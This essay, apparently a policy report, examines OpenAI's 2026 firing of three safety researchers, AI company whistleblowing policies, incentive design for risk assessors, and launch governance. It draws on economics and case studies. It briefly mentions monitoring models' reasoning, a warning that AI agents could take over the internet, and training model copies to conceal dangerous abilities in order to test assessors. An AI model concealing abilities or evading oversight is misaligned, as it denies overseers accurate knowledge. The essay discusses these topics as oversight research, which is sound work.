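On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let two research groups examine its internal records of the break-in. One was METR, which evaluates the risk of losing control of AI.

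A week later the three gave their own accounts, which come mainly from KJZZ and from The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026):

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, as OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
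| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access from earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason only orally and without details. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour.

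In a joint letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They denied leaking a story to the press and said they had discussed their outside contacts with executives and board members, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The three asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

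OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

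None of these accounts, the latest from 9 October, contains an independent finding. METR declined to comment. According to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC understood that OpenAI had not dismissed the three for raising safety concerns, but it did not name its source.

OpenAI may have had good reasons. Safety researchers learn how to get around a model's safeguards and how the company protects its systems, and a leak could help thieves or attackers. An executive's inbox may contain private information about other employees. Employers often have legal reasons not to describe a former employee's misconduct in public, so OpenAI's public silence is only weak evidence against the company. Withholding the details from the employees themselves is harder to justify. If Korbak's account is accurate, he could not answer the accusation, and his colleagues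 could not learn which rule to follow.

OpenAI's history also makes people suspicious. In 2024 it dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a document with outside researchers six months earlier. He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about security. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary published at the time, had found no denial of his account. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's explanation made it look worse, which may be one reason it has said so little this time.

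The two sides' explanations of the 2026 dismissals could both be true. The three employees may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were critics. Checking this would require comparing their cases with similar breaches by employees who had not criticised the company. Outsiders cannot do this, but OpenAI could let an independent reviewer read the files and publish only the conclusion. That would protect the confidential details and give staff much better evidence than another assurance.

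The effect on staff does not depend on who is right. Zohar says employees take their cue from what bosses do, and OpenAI's employees saw three outspoken colleagues leave at once, for reasons the company would not explain. They also have reason to discount what leaders say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to June, found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' conduct. Clear rules on talking to outside safety groups would help more than reassurances, because employees could see whether their managers followed the rules.

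### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, in force since January 2026, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct. Employees may report concerns to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but the policy defines authorities as regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies, so METR does not count. The promise about outside reporting therefore does not cover an employee who gives METR a document without permission, even if the document reveals a danger.

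OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. When someone raises a safety concern, such as a weak safeguard or a departure from the Preparedness Framework, the compliance team consults experts and tries to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can also refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

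OpenAI stresses that this review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadlines for it. OpenAI would thus formally investigate a credible claim that a researcher had leaked a test result, but not the researcher's claim that the result made a launch too dangerous. It does count intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct. In the hypothetical company, an assessor who reported a safety concern on the Saturday before a Monday launch might not get an answer before the launch.

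The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI had extended the policy from 3 pages to 13 and made a compliance team responsible for handling reports. AIWI had previously criticised the role of the company's lawyers in that process. AIWI found no right of appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no data on how well the reporting channel works. It also found no mention of the monthly updates to people who report and the quarterly reports to directors that California law requires, although OpenAI may provide these anyway.

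Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework but not other violations of the law, so AIWI (2025) did not count it as a complete whistleblowing policy. In a 2025 survey, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

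These policies would have been of limited use to most of those who protested in 2026. Coxon and Robinson objected mainly to how their companies chose to operate, whether or not the companies were breaking their own rules. Anthropic's policy does not cover such an objection. OpenAI's does, but the compliance team can close the case by concluding that the right people made the decision. NASA's dissent procedure goes further by letting the objector appeal to the agency's top official.

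AIWI warns that a company's promises are usually not legally enforceable unless the company makes them binding, and that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

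### How much influence staff have

Curi reported on 2 October that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other companies. The best are so scarce that competition for them has driven pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

Curi reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the speed of its technological progress ultimately drove the company's positions. Curi's sources add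 that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI. Researchers may therefore deserve only part of the credit.

All these examples concern politics. Curi does not report that researchers stopped a launch or widened a safety margin. An employee who can embarrass the company over a donation may still have no say in a risk decision. A junior assessor or a contractor cannot threaten to take rare skills to a competitor. Even rare skills offer only limited protection, since Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring AI systems' reasoning.

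A second Axios report, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought the problems of controlling unreleased models could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would put profit before safety and felt these leaders were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are…*.

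OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…* reports that neither company responded to the specific charge that its executives might put profit first.

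Anonymity lets employees speak without risking their jobs, but readers can't judge how much an anonymous source knows or has to gain. Two dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of two companies with thousands of employees, and neither are people who resign. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a chilling effect on researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of advanced AI, but he could not say why all the others had left.

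The bias could go in either direction. Worried employees are more likely to resign or call a reporter, which makes discontent look more common than it is. But some employees who share their worries may keep quiet because they don't want to lose their jobs or equity.

The charge that executives are out of touch can also mean two things. Managers may be filtering out bad news, as Campos and colleagues describe, so that executives underestimate the danger. Or executives may know about the danger and disagree with staff about what to do. The second seems more likely at Anthropic, because Amodei has warned publicly that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, and the company's share prospectus lists existential risks to humanity. Better reporting channels would help if managers were filtering the news, but they would do little about a disagreement, because the executives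 have already heard the objection and still make the decision.

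## How do pay, promotion and deadlines affect risk assessment?

Executives often have a financial interest in how they respond to an objection to a launch, and so do many of their staff. A company can pay a bonus when a model ships, promote the people who shipped it and give everyone shares that rise in value as the company succeeds. It has no equally simple way to reward careful testing, because testing usually produces a report whose quality few people can judge. Economic theory predicts that rewarding one task can lead people to neglect another, and an experiment with bank staff suggests that pay can also change how experienced professionals judge a risk.

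### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

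The opponents' worry applies to any job that combines a task that is easy to measure with one that is hard to measure. Take an engineer at an AI company who divides her effort between shipping a model (s) and assessing its risks (a). Each unit of shipping earns her p, and each unit of assessment earns her q. These rewards include praise, promotion prospects and her own satisfaction, so q can be above zero even if the company pays nothing for assessment. Effort also costs her something, in tiredness and lost evenings:

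cost = s²/2 + a²/2 + gsa

Because of the squared terms, each further hour on a task is harder for her than the last. The number g measures how much harder one task becomes when she works more on the other. The tasks don't interfere with each other if g is 0, and they compete for almost the same time and attention if it is close to 1.

The engineer chooses the efforts that leave her with the most after costs, which means making ps + qa − cost as large as possible. At that point, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs:

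p = s + ga

q = a + gs

The first equation gives s = p − ga. Putting this into the second gives q = a + gp − g²a, and therefore

a = (q − gp) / (1 − g²)

The same steps give s = (p − gq) / (1 − g²). If the formula for a gives a negative number, she does no assessment at all. With g at 0.5 and q at 0.6, the results are:

| Reward for shipping (p) | Effort on shipping (s) | Effort on assessment (a) |
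|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the reward for shipping doubles, the employee stops working on risk assessment, even though the reward for assessment has not changed. Her total effort rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so her manager sees her working harder than before.

To bring assessment back to 0.4 while p stays at 1.2, the company would have to raise q from 0.6 to 0.9, but it is hard to pay for something you can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the company can instead lower the reward for the competing task. If a unit of either task is worth 1 to the company, the best reward for shipping is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, half of what shipping is worth. If the whole job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure, and both parts draw on the same attention, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They think this is why homeowners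 rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time.

An AI company that did this calculation honestly would probably still pay employees too much for shipping products. Much of the benefit of good risk assessment goes to people outside the company, so the company will value it at less than it is worth to society as a whole.

Deadlines affect assessment by raising g. Early in a project, testing may help with shipping, because an engineer who has tested a model understands it better. If so, g is negative, and a reward for shipping also increases assessment. In the last week before a launch, each hour can go to only one of the tasks, so g is high. Assessment stops once p reaches q/g, which is 1.2 when g is 0.5 and 0.75 when g is 0.8. A bonus that did no harm early in the project could therefore stop assessment just before launch.

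Nobody knows the value of g at an AI company, and engineers are not motivated only by their own gain. But Anthropic says it had the same problem in 2024, when its teams prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing, which was harder to measure.

### BP and the wrong kind of safety

A bonus for safety can have the same effect if it rewards the kind of safety that is easiest to count. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. In January 2007, an independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied on injury rates to judge safety at its American refineries, and had mistaken improvement in those rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

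Refinery managers can reduce injury rates by getting people to hold handrails and wear gloves. Preventing an explosion depends on maintaining valves, alarms and pipes, which a refinery can neglect for years without changing its injury rate. A bonus for low injury rates therefore gives managers a reason to focus on preventing minor injuries. In the two-task model, this work corresponds to shipping, and preventing explosions corresponds to assessment.

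An AI company would be making a mistake if it paid managers according to the share of planned tests their teams completed before launch. Managers would then favour quick tests. They would leave attempts to draw out a model's hidden abilities until last, because these take longer and may produce nothing.

### An experiment with loan officers

Evidence from banking suggests that a badly designed bonus can bias people's risk assessments, whereas in the two-task model it only makes them do less assessment. For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited more than 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years of experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had later repaid. The six applications in each session included four from borrowers who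 had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had turned down, but the officers did not know this mix.

The researchers varied at random how they paid the officers:

- Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 rupees for declining.
- Under the volume scheme, an officer earned a bonus for every approval, whatever happened to the loan.
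- Under the strict scheme, an officer earned a larger reward for approving good loans but paid a penalty for approving bad ones.

The volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, from 71% under the baseline, and reduced the profit per loan by up to 5% of the typical loan size. Officers on the strict scheme read more of each file and approved 11 percentage points fewer of the loans that went bad, while their total lending fell only slightly.

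The officers also rated the risk of each application. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would never review the ratings. But officers on the volume bonus gave the same loans better ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results (the study's introduction gives 0.3). A shift of 0.16 would move a loan from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. That is small, but it could decide the borderline cases that people argue about.

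Cole and colleagues cannot tell why this happened. The officers may have looked less hard for warning signs, although those on the volume bonus did not clearly read less of the files than those on the baseline. They may instead have been embarrassed to approve a loan they had rated poorly, or preferred to believe that the loans they wanted to approve were good. Whatever the reason, a bank that introduced a volume bonus could end up with worse loans that looked safer in its records. The directors of an AI company could be misled in the same way if they relied on risk ratings from people who gain from a launch.

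The experiment probably understates some effects, because the officers earned only about one and a half times their normal hourly wage, far less than an AI researcher may have at stake. It probably overstates others, because in their real jobs the officers had careers to protect, which might have made them more careful there. The officers did not approve everything even when a volume bonus made that the most profitable choice, so professional pride or concern for their reputation still had some influence.

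Banks can also check risk judgments sooner than AI companies can. More than 90% of the defaults on these loans occurred within five months, so a bank can soon tell which officers judged well. An AI company that launches a dangerous model may see no harm for years, or may never learn how close it came to causing harm.

### What happened to bank chiefs who owned shares

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses that rewarded bankers for short-term profits. One remedy is to pay leaders in shares that they keep for years, so that they lose money if their decisions turn out badly. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether American banks did better when their chief executives had more to lose.

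At the end of 2006, the typical bank chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Yet banks whose chief executives' wealth depended more on the share price did worse. Banks one standard deviation higher on this measure had, on average, a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008 and a return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that larger cash bonuses or more options had made results worse.

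The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and many lost very large sums. The most plausible explanation is that they wrongly believed the risks they took would benefit shareholders. The study cannot show that owning shares caused them to take those risks, because confident people may both hold on to more shares and take more risks. But it shows that a large stake in a company does not guarantee caution.

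Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue the opposite, that pay led bank executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The dispute depends partly on which years are counted. A chief executive who kept his shares through the crash lost a fortune, but he may already have cashed out another in the good years. If so, his losses in 2008 would not prove that his incentives were sound.

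Paying leaders in shares has a further weakness in AI, even if they keep the shares for life. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, while the harm to others has no such limit. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and launching a model now has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage and wiping the company out. For shareholders, the expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or $8.9 billion, so a chief executive who served long-term shareholders perfectly would launch. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected result is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000, a loss of $10.1 billion.

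Bank shareholders are in a similar position, since deposit insurance covers some of the losses when a bank fails. Paying leaders in long-term shares is therefore a good way to discourage them from sacrificing the company's future for this year's profit, but it does little to stop them from imposing risks on the public.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft is one of the few large technology companies to have publicly changed executive pay after a failure to control risk. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated serious incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security.

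Security first affected executive pay at Microsoft when Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his bonus to reflect his personal accountability for it. The bonus formula gave him $10.66 million for the financial year that ended in June 2024, but the board paid him $5.2 million, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*. The other four executives named in the document received their bonuses in full. Under the formula, the board had given Nadella 150% of the target for product and strategy, citing among other things that he had reaffirmed security as the company's top priority.

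The cut was a signal that staff would notice, since leaders seldom ask for less money. But he was still paid about $79 million that year, according to Windows Central, so the cut was between 6% and 7% of what he would otherwise have received.

Security became a separate category in Nadella's bonus from the 2025 financial year. In the 2024 plan, 70% of his bonus depended on revenue and profit, and 30% on three performance categories that counted 10% each. His target bonus was $7.5 million, three times his salary of $2.5 million. If the three categories still counted 10% each in 2025, security would have determined $750,000 of his target bonus. That is about 1.3% of his total target pay, which included a $50 million share award.

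In Microsoft's plan for 2024, the share award depended on measures such as revenue from cloud services and advertising. Growth at Azure, its cloud business, made up 35% of the target award, or $17.5 million. The company had just revised these measures to reflect its shift to AI. None of them concerned security, and the changes it announced for 2025 did not add a security measure. In terms of the two-task model, Microsoft raised q a little and left p very high.

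Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before they vote, covers the first year under the new plan. The board gave Nadella an average of 151.67% of target across the three categories, the same as the year before. His total pay rose by 22% to $96.5 million, of which about $9.5 million was cash bonus. The new category had no visible effect on this part of his bonus. That doesn't prove the board ignored security, because the categories had changed and he may have earned the score.

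The payout for each category could range from nothing to twice its target, so he would have received about $1.5 million less for the worst possible security score than for the best, a difference of less than 2% of his pay for the year.

It is harder to say whether Microsoft became more secure. Its *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports significant progress in its security programme, but that is the company's own judgement. The proxy statement's account of Nadella's work on security also mentions that the company has nearly 1.5 million security customers. Sales of security products are easier to count than attacks that never happened, but a board that used sales to measure how many attacks were prevented would make BP's mistake.

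Linking pay to security may still have been worthwhile. It gave the directors a set time each year to ask what each executive had done about security, and executives may care about a bad score for reasons other than money. But it is weak evidence that a small safety bonus can offset a large bonus for growth.

### What AI staff gain from a launch

Staff at the leading AI companies often receive shares as part of their pay. Until a company goes public, they can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. A stock-market listing makes selling much easier, and The Irish Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one.

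How much an assessor's shares in the company influence her depends on the finding. If she owns shares worth $2 million and her finding would delay an important model and reduce the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000. Most findings have no measurable effect on the company's value, so she can usually report them without thinking about her shares. The exceptions are findings that could stop a major launch, and the company needs unbiased judgement most on those.

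She also has to work with colleagues whose shares would lose value because of her report, which can influence her even if nobody threatens her. If 2,000 people each own as much as she does, the report would cost them $200 million in total.

Delaying a new model is especially hard in the months before a company lists its shares, because investors want to see a successful release and a delay may lower the price or postpone the date on which staff can sell. Employees usually have to wait several months after the listing before selling, which gives them a reason to avoid an early disaster but much less reason to worry about a harm that appears three years later. A listing also gives executives a legal reason not to play down a known danger, because the company has to describe its main risks in its prospectus and investors can sue if it misleads them.

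Launch dates also act as incentives, even when no bonus depends on them. Once a chief executive has promised customers a model in June, people are much more likely to notice who delayed it than who skipped a test. David Robinson complained that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next. In a workplace like that the pressure is constant, and an employee who plans to test more thoroughly after a launch will already be working on the next one.

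Promotion may matter more than any bonus, because it affects years of pay and shows colleagues what leaders value. AI companies publish little about how they decide promotions. An employee can easily describe a model she shipped to a promotion committee, but an assessor whose work led to a safer release can only describe the harm that might have happened otherwise. In Burris's experiment, people also rated employees who challenged a policy as poorer performers. A committee could therefore turn down an assessor who delays two launches, even if no one on it means to punish her.

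### Paying assessors separately

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting tasks that are hard to measure and tasks that are easy to measure in separate jobs. The company can then reward one employee strongly for measurable results and pay another mainly a fixed wage. At an AI company, this would mean giving risk assessors a good salary and no bonus tied to a launch date, sales or the number of models released.

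Shares are harder to deal with. Instead of granting shares to assessors, the company could give them the same value in cash on the grant date, so that later launches don't affect what they receive. This protects their judgement, but they will resent it if the share price then triples and their colleagues become rich. Good assessors may move to product teams, leaving the company with weaker ones. A higher salary would help, though it could hardly match the gains from a very successful listing.

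A company could get around such a rule without breaking it by promising an assessor a well-paid job in a product team after the launch, or by letting the product manager contribute to her appraisal. To prevent this, leaders could let experienced assessors from other projects decide assessors' promotions, and require an assessor to wait a year before joining a team whose model she has judged. It also matters whom the assessor reports to and whether she can stop a launch.

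Even when separate staff assess risk, the engineers who build the model often see the first sign of trouble, and they would still earn more by shipping. If the company rewards them even more for shipping because assessment is now someone else's job, they may stop reporting what they notice. The company should therefore also reduce launch bonuses for engineers whose reports the assessors depend on. Removing a bonus is simpler than finding a good way to measure careful assessment, and much harder to game.

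### Deferring pay and taking it back

Regulators and boards often prefer to delay bonuses or take them back later (clawback). Cole and colleagues tested versions of both. When loan officers had to pay to see parts of a file, those on the strict scheme bought about 1.2 more sections per application than those on the baseline. This extra effort disappeared when the researchers delayed the same payments by 90 days, because a delay weakens any incentive, including a good one.

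Loans approved under a deferred volume bonus were more profitable than those approved under an immediate one, so deferral may have made volume bonuses less harmful. This suggests that a company that insists on launch bonuses should at least delay them. It should recognize careful assessment straight away.

In a test similar to clawback, the researchers gave officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad decisions. The officers seemed to screen slightly more carefully, but the differences could have been due to chance. A larger sum might have had more effect.

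Clawback is a weak deterrent when harm is unlikely or slow to appear. Suppose a company holds back an executive's $1 million bonus for three years and cancels it if the model causes serious harm in that time. If she thinks the chance of this is 1%, she expects to lose $10,000, which she would ignore if launching on time were worth $100,000 to her. If the harm would take five years to appear, she would already have the bonus, so clawback would give her no reason to delay the launch.

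Microsoft's policy lets the company recover pay if it has to correct its accounts or if there was misconduct, so an executive who honestly misjudged a danger would keep the money.

Executives are likely to game clawback by not recording the event that triggers it. An executive who will lose $1 million if the company declares a serious incident has a strong reason to call it a near miss. Leaders can reduce this danger by making pay depend on conduct they can check at the time. Even if a model caused no harm, a company could cancel the bonus of anyone who withheld an assessor's finding from the decision-makers, changed a test after seeing the result or launched before answering a recorded objection. Executives might respond by keeping awkward discussions out of writing, so the company should treat a missing record as a breach too.

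### Credit for finding hazards

A company could also reward staff for each hazard they find, which would make careful assessment visible. Many software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws.

Paying staff for each hazard they find would also encourage them to over-report. An assessor paid $2,000 per hazard could split one flaw into five reports, or describe a minor problem as an alarming one. An engineer could even leave a fault in place for a friend to report. Under Measure 8.3, companies should encourage unbiased assessment, but a reward for bad news also creates a bias. After reading many exaggerated reports, leaders might ignore an accurate one.

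The strict scheme for loan officers avoided this by paying them for approving good loans and penalising them for approving bad ones, which was possible because the researchers knew the outcomes. An AI company could create known outcomes on a small scale by training a copy of a model to have a dangerous ability that it normally conceals, mixing it with ordinary copies, and recording which assessors found it and which raised false alarms. This would measure the skill the company wants, but assessors would try to learn how their colleagues usually hide such abilities, and might get better at finding planted dangers than real ones. The company would have to keep changing how the abilities are hidden, and preferably have people from outside the team prepare the models.

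For everyday work, leaders can credit assessors for the quality of an assessment, whatever it finds. Two experienced assessors from another project could judge whether the tests were difficult enough and whether the assessors disclosed the gaps in their work. An assessor who searched thoroughly and found nothing would then get as much credit as one who found a serious flaw. Reviewers may judge their colleagues generously, especially if they expect to swap roles next time, so an outsider should occasionally repeat the review.

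### Reserving time for assessment

The remaining remedy is to require assessment rather than pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that companies often use rules in place of rewards when performance is hard to measure. In the two-task model, suppose the reward for shipping is 1.2, so that the engineer would do no assessment. If the company requires her to put 0.4 units of effort into assessment, her effort on shipping, s, falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, because s = 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4.

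The hypothetical company with the June launch could reserve four weeks for each of two rounds of assessment and two weeks for the decision. To launch on 22 June, the engineers would have to hand over the final version by 13 April. If they finished on 27 April, the launch would move to 6 July without anyone having to ask for a delay. The chief executive would do better to promise customers that the model will launch ten weeks after the final version is ready than to promise a specific date.

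Product teams would soon find ways around this. They could hand over an unfinished version on 13 April so that the ten weeks begin, then keep changing the model during the tests. Managers could also give assessors other work during the reserved weeks, or leave them waiting for computing power. The company therefore needs to define when the ten weeks begin, and a sensible rule is that they begin when assessors have a version that nobody will change and the staff and computing power they asked for. If engineers then change the model anyway, the assessors decide which tests to repeat, and the date moves accordingly.

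Reserving time for risk assessment does not ensure that people use it well. Loan officers on the volume bonus read about as much of each file as those on the baseline scheme, but still gave the loans better ratings. An assessor with ten weeks and a large bonus for launching might do the same, so reserved time works best for people whose pay does not depend on the result. Leaders would also be strongly tempted to make an exception and shorten the ten weeks if a rival launched in May. They should decide beforehand who may grant such an exception, and it should not be someone who will earn more if the model ships on time.

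## Who can hold back a model, and have they done so?

Whoever decides on exceptions needs enough power to refuse one the chief executive wants. Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code covers who is responsible for systemic risk, but not who can stop a launch.

Companies that sign the Code must assign four responsibilities. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. In the hypothetical company with the June launch, it could look like this:

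| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks a model creates and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product, who hand narrower duties to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helping research and product teams manage risk, checking on them and assessing the risks | The responsible scaling officer |
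| Assurance | Telling the board whether these processes are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The executive who monitors risk must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may create systemic risk. Otherwise a head of research could judge whether her own model was too dangerous to launch. Small companies also need such an executive, but that person may have other duties.

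Even with this separation, the monitoring executive may report to a chief executive who has promised customers a model in June, and Measure 8.1 does not cover who sets the monitoring executive's pay. At the hypothetical company, the officer can block a launch only because the company's own framework requires the officer and the chief executive to decide jointly.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's governing bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. It does not specify amounts. Information matters as much as staff and computing power, because assessors who cannot see how engineers trained a model may test for the wrong dangers.

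### Who paid for safety on the Columbia shuttle

A safety office can be formally separate from the people it checks and still depend on them. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

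The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could therefore easily influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be funded by NASA's headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant waivers from technical standards. Before the Challenger accident, the booster project's own manager had granted such waivers.

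An AI company could copy this by having the board set the assessors' budget and computing allowance once a year, so that the head of product could not cut them during the year. Someone outside research and product would rule on exceptions to the framework. Nobody can know whether such an authority would have saved Columbia's crew. Foam had hit earlier shuttles that landed safely, so independent engineers might also have thought it harmless.

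### Banks with stronger risk officers

The Columbia board studied one accident, but researchers can compare many banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examined the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies, partly through the standing of the chief risk officer. Companies with stronger risk management before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, stronger risk management in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses and higher returns on assets the next year.

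Extreme losses are much closer to the Code's subject than the cuts and slips that most safety researchers count. But powerful risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. A cautious chief executive may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid bad loans, so the officer's standing may result from the bank's caution.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI companies is that a bank's shareholders benefit when its risk officer prevents a ruinous loan, while an AI company's shareholders may lose from a blocked launch. The AI company's chief executive therefore has less reason to give a risk officer that much power.

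### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can reappoint members each year. They can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

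OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and in 2024 the committee gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters, a reporter at The Verge. When directors make decisions on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This requirement is one of 20 concessions OpenAI made when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this concession the most important. A director could still argue that a launch pays for research that serves the mission.

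OpenAI promises to document the reports the advisory group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. In its governance rules, OpenAI makes no similar promise to record the chief executive's reasons for overriding a recommendation. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it could give good reasons for a launch without mentioning that the group had advised against it.

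In the framework it wrote for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI assigns oversight in Europe to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI does not name an executive in this document who monitors risk and has no role in research or product, and it refers readers to its older framework for details. The older framework mentions a leader of the safety organisation but does not bar this person from other duties. The full version of the 2026 framework that the AI Office receives may be clearer.

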